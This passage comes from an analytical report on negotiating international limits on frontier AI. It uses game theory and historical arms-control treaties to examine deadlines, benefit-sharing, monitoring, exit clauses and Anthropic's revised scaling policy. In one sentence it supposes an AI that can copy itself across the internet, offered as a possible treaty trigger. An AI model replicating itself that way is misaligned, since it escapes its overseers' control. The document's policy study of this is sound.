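Estimates of the time left vary even more. Brundage's forecast for computer-based work points to 2027. AI 2027's decisive vote would move to early 2029 if progress continued at the slower pace its authors measured. Plan A assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and Kreps's range is about 2040 to 2055. These estimates refer to different thresholds, but each implies a deadline.

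Table 18. Latest start of talks for a treaty to be in force at the threshold

| Threshold | At New START's pace | At SALT I's pace | At the INF Treaty's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | March 2026 | February 2025 | Mid-2021 |
| Early 2029 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2026 | Mid-2022 |
| Start of 2030 | Spring 2028 | Early 2027 | Mid-2023 |
| Start of 2040 | Spring 2038 | Early 2037 | Mid-2033 |

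By late 2026, when the United States and China had opened a dialogue but were not negotiating limits, every date in the first row had passed. For a threshold in 2030, talks at SALT I's pace would have to begin almost immediately. Even these dates are optimistic, because they assume inspectors can start work the day the treaty takes effect. If engineers need two years to develop reliable ways of monitoring chips, and start only after the signing, every date in the table moves two years earlier. The delay may disappear if they do this work during the negotiations.

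A short deadline also makes it riskier to wait for a shock. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of an accident that could push both governments into an agreement. If talks could usefully begin at any time in the next three years, the chance of at least one such accident in that period is about 49 per cent. Over 13 years, it is about 95 per cent. If Kreps is right about the date, governments can afford to study the risks for several years and still expect an opportunity. If the threshold is near, they do better to begin with a narrow agreement that they can already verify, and to treat any accident as a chance to finish an agreement already well under way.

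Slower progress therefore means that the best time to negotiate technical limits comes later. It is a much weaker reason to delay the agreement on sharing, because one country could pull clearly ahead long before the threshold, which would end the uncertainty about who will lead. The leader's promise to share would also become harder to believe as the leader grew strong enough to break it, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war.

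Governments can also gain time by slowing AI development while they negotiate. If both halved their pace, three years of progress would take six, nearly enough for talks as long as those on the INF Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set a precedent in late 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a test ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a long series of explosions that it had clearly prepared in advance. The test ban treaty was not signed for nearly two more years.

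## Would institutions set up early hold once the stakes rise?

Early lock-in means setting up rules while the stakes are low so that they still bind when the stakes are high. An AI agreement signed in 2027 could do this only if it changed what a government would later gain by racing, or what it would know about its rival. Otherwise the two countries would play the same game as before. The nuclear test moratorium that the Soviet Union broke in 1961 had no penalties and no inspectors.

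Signing an agreement gives a state some reason to comply, because breaking it would damage the state's reputation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects this to be the main reason for obeying a limit on AI if no country can shut down another's computers. With *G* at 10 and *c* at 4, a country gains 6 by racing against a restrained rival, so the damage to its reputation would have to exceed 6 to deter it. Finke thinks reputation matters most if states with advanced AI keep trading with states that lack it, which he considers uncertain.

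### Sharing the prize

A promise to share the benefits could narrow the prize gap as much as the defences in the Rideout example. If transformative AI is worth 60 to the country that gets it first and 10 to the other, a payment of 17.5 from the winner leaves the two countries with 42.5 and 27.5. The gap again falls from 50 to 15, which lowers *G* from 10 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

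This assumes that the winner is certain to pay. If both governments have doubts, the gap they expect is larger.

Table 19. A promise to share 17.5, with *c* = 4

| Chance that the winner pays | Expected prize gap | *G* | Game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5 | 6.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | no level is enough |
| 80% | 22 | 4.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | no level is enough |
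| 90% | 18.5 | 3.7 | Assurance game | above 92.5% |
| 100% | 15 | 3 | Assurance game | above 75% |

The game changes only if the governments think the winner is more than about 86 per cent likely to pay. A promise to split everything equally would need to be only 60 per cent credible, but the winner would have more reason to refuse, because it would have to hand over 25.

A winner might well pay the loser as agreed if it still needed the loser's trade or feared its weapons. The commitment problem returns if the winner has a decisive advantage, because it would then have no need to pay.

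Stafford and Trager explain why money is a poor way to buy restraint. A leader that pays in instalments will stop once the laggard has fallen too far behind to race, and the laggard, expecting this, will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. In their model, such a pact can survive even when the sides can't monitor each other perfectly. A government that wants benefit sharing to last should therefore start sharing well before anyone wins the race.

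Sharing technology has its own risk, since the laggard may use what it learns to race. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a debate over whether the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which made a similar trade, has done more harm than good.

Companies could make the promise instead. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI developers pledge a share of their profits in advance. The share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to the world economy, much as income tax rates rise with income. A court could enforce such a pledge, but a government could cancel it by passing a law or taking over the company.

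### Monitors and shared computers

Monitoring equipment gives each government better grounds for confidence in the other's restraint and lets it respond sooner to cheating, but it doesn't change *G* or *c*. In the assurance game in the last row of Table 19, reliable monitors could change a government's choice by raising its confidence from 60 to 90 per cent, but they would not change its choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

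Building the monitors early helps because a hurried treaty can't produce them. Inspectors would have trouble getting access, since useful inspections would expose the secrets that worried Vaynman and Volpe. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that companies would have commercial reasons to help enforce the proposed standards for military AI, such as higher prices from government customers and the risk of losing large markets by staying out.

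A state can end monitoring by expelling inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning but didn't prevent the test. For AI, the warning would be much shorter if a state had unmonitored chips ready, and longer if it first had to buy chips and build somewhere to run them.

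Joint control of computing, through measures such as digital locks like Plan A's kill switches, would lower *G* directly. A country that broke the agreement would have only its hidden or unlocked machines to race with. If racing alone raised its chance of winning by less than 8 percentage points instead of 20, *G* would fall below 4 and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. The country could still seize the machines on its own soil and try to remove the locks, so the arrangement would last only as long as breaking the locks is harder than obtaining new chips.

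A single international AI project would go further, leaving no rival to beat as long as its members kept no projects of their own. Finke warns that it would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the treaty lifted its limits only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### Agreeing now to decide later

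Governments that don't fear today's systems might still promise to stop if a test shows that an AI can copy itself across the internet, or if an accident kills a certain number of people. They would give up nothing until that happens. Both sides would also know when to stop, which matters in an assurance game.

Somebody has to decide whether the trigger has been met. Suppose a dangerous capability appears and each government's experts have a 70 per cent chance of recognising it, independently of each other. If both must agree, the pause starts only 49 per cent of the time. If either can start it, the chance rises to 91 per cent, but the chance of a false alarm also rises, from 1 per cent to 19 per cent if each side has a 10 per cent chance of raising one. The experts may not be impartial either, since a leading country has a reason to deny that the trigger has been met and a country that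 is behind has a reason to insist that it has.

Rules that depend on incidents are also open to manipulation. Finke considers lifting limits after a period without AI accidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. If an accident would instead trigger new limits, a laggard could cause one to bring them about.

In September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* recommended that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns. That would be a modest start toward agreeing on what should count as a trigger.

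A framework treaty postpones even more. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to study damage to the ozone layer but didn't require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those cuts in 1987. A framework treaty doesn't change states' payoffs at first, though it gives negotiators shared research and a place to meet. A state can defeat it by refusing the later protocol, as the United States did when it declined to ratify the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

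Several proposals adapt this idea to AI, including one for a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. MIRI's plan for a halt, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to full restrictions. Governments can therefore act before they have the political will for a halt, but they can also stop at any stage.

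Finke reverses the order because AI moves much faster than ozone damage did. His treaty would cap the computing power used in training from the start and settle the conditions for raising the cap later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government would gain less by stalling than under the Vienna model, because it would remain under the cap while talks continued instead of being free to race.

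### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew part of a September 2023 safety commitment before the stakes reached their highest level. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain capability thresholds. If its safeguards didn't keep up with its models, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

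Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The second reason was that governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety. The third was that the company might be unable to provide the most demanding safeguards by itself, citing a RAND report's finding that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it also mentioned "heightened competition".

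According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because falling behind would itself be bad for safety. Anthropic had promised to restrain itself even if its competitors did not, which is the worst outcome for a player in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. It replaced that promise with a list of measures it would take regardless and another list it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

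Critics saw a broken promise. A commenter on LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now thought no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The reply that only a shared rule can work is consistent with game theory, but Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it adopted the policy in 2023.

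*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a shared pledge would have had trouble too. In its model, a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again once all had agreed. If one laboratory slows alone, its rivals' response depends on the prize. With three laboratories, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow as well if the prize is more than three times the stake, and to speed up if it is less.

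Other parts of Anthropic's policy lasted. The company kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had activated in May 2025, and GovAI notes that it didn't lower any existing protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In the new version, Anthropic also promises public risk reports every three to six months. So the company kept the commitments that it could already meet or that produced information, but dropped the one that would have slowed it down at a critical moment. Anthropic could also change the policy without outside approval, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4.

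### Treaties about distant prizes

The Antarctic Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, suspends disputes over territory and lets each signatory with full voting rights inspect any station at any time. Nobody could profit from Antarctic minerals then. When interest in them grew, governments negotiated mining rules, which they completed in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them and states banned mining in 1991. The existing treaty helped produce a stricter rule as mining profits seemed to come closer. But Antarctic mining has never become commercially viable, so nobody knows whether the ban would hold if mining offered a large and immediate profit.

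The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted too, partly because states have been able to interpret its wording to allow what they wanted to do. It forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit and claiming territory on the Moon. The Soviet Union soon tested a weapon designed to complete less than one full orbit, and American officials accepted that this didn't break the treaty. In 2015 the United States gave its companies the right to own whatever they mined in space, while maintaining that this wasn't a territorial claim. A state can undo a treaty in this way without leaving it, and AI treaties would be even more open to interpretation. If a treaty capped training, for example, a company could describe the next stage of its work as testing.

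The superpowers also gave up fairly little by accepting the orbital ban, since missiles on land and in submarines could already reach the same targets. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Transformative AI has no ready substitute either, unless a government thinks weaker AI would be enough.

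### Two treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Like a limit on AI, it restricted future technology as well as existing weapons. Both sides gave up little by obeying it at first, because neither knew how to stop thousands of incoming warheads. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of new kinds of defence, but the treaty had defenders in Congress, which restricted funding for tests that relied on this reading.

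By 2001 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials wanted a defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. These changes altered the payoffs of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, even though its text was the same. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect, but both countries still agreed to cut their deployed warheads.

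New START failed in stages before it expired on 5 February 2026. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used in 2021. President Putin offered to keep the limits for longer. President Trump said, "If it expires, it expires," and called the treaty badly negotiated, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

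Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal between the two countries to do nothing drastic for six months. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way, because Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they produced no replacement treaty (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*). The inherited definitions and inspection methods that had made New START quick to negotiate were not enough to produce a successor.

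### Leaving by the front door

Table 20. Exit terms of five treaties

| Treaty | Length | Notice needed to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934; ended in 1936 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Unlimited | 2 years, and only after a failed amendment | In force |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Unlimited | 1 year | In force |
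| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |

An exit clause makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government that changes its mind can leave. It can also make cheating less attractive than leaving openly. With *G* at 10 and *c* at 4, a country that races in secret gains 6, but one that gives notice and waits faces a rival that is also ready to race, and both lose 4. The protection fails if the country uses the notice period to prepare.

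Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. He considers a case in which a state outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside state could catch up, he would leave out the exit clause.

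A fixed term has a different weakness, because both sides know when it will end. Companies that expect a limit to expire in five years can stockpile chips and research for that date, and can lobby against renewal as it approaches. As in the last round of a repeated game, each side then has less reason to cooperate because it has less future cooperation to lose.

### The case against lock-in

An early rule, such as a cap on training computation, may outlast its usefulness. Finke adds that those who benefit from a limit may spend money to keep it even after AI has become safe. None of the treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose will have been achieved.

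Governments can reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad rule by making rules lapse unless renewed, but good rules can then lapse too, as New START did. If a rule instead continues until everyone agrees to end it, a single member can keep a bad one in place. The choice depends on whether losing a good rule would be worse than keeping a bad one. People who think premature superintelligence could kill everyone will accept years of unnecessary delay to avoid it, while those who expect AI to cure diseases soon will weigh the deaths that the delay causes.

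A treaty can also freeze the leader's advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and resentment of that ratio helped lead Japan to withdraw. China raises a similar objection today. It has more than 600 nuclear warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts limits, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) and Kang report. China would have much the same objection to a freeze on AI data centres if the United States has about ten times as much computing infrastructure, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* estimated.

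An equal cap on the size of training runs would avoid this by letting the laggard catch up to the cap, but that would also make the leader less willing to sign. A promised share of the benefits could compensate the laggard for accepting a freeze, if it believed the promise would be kept.

The remaining objection is that a treaty may make governments less watchful. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed regular inspections, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large secret programme to make bomb material. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accepted it. Such repairs take time, and governments may have none after a mistake about transformative AI.

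The harm from misplaced confidence depends on what the government is wrong about. Suppose the winner is sure to share, so *G* is 3, and a government holds back because it is 90 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. If the true chance is only 60 per cent, holding back leaves it 0.6 worse off on average than racing would. If the winner will never share, *G* is really 10, and the same choice leaves it 7.6 worse off. A government can test its belief about a rival's restraint with inspections while the agreement is in force, but it can't test a promise to share until someone has won.
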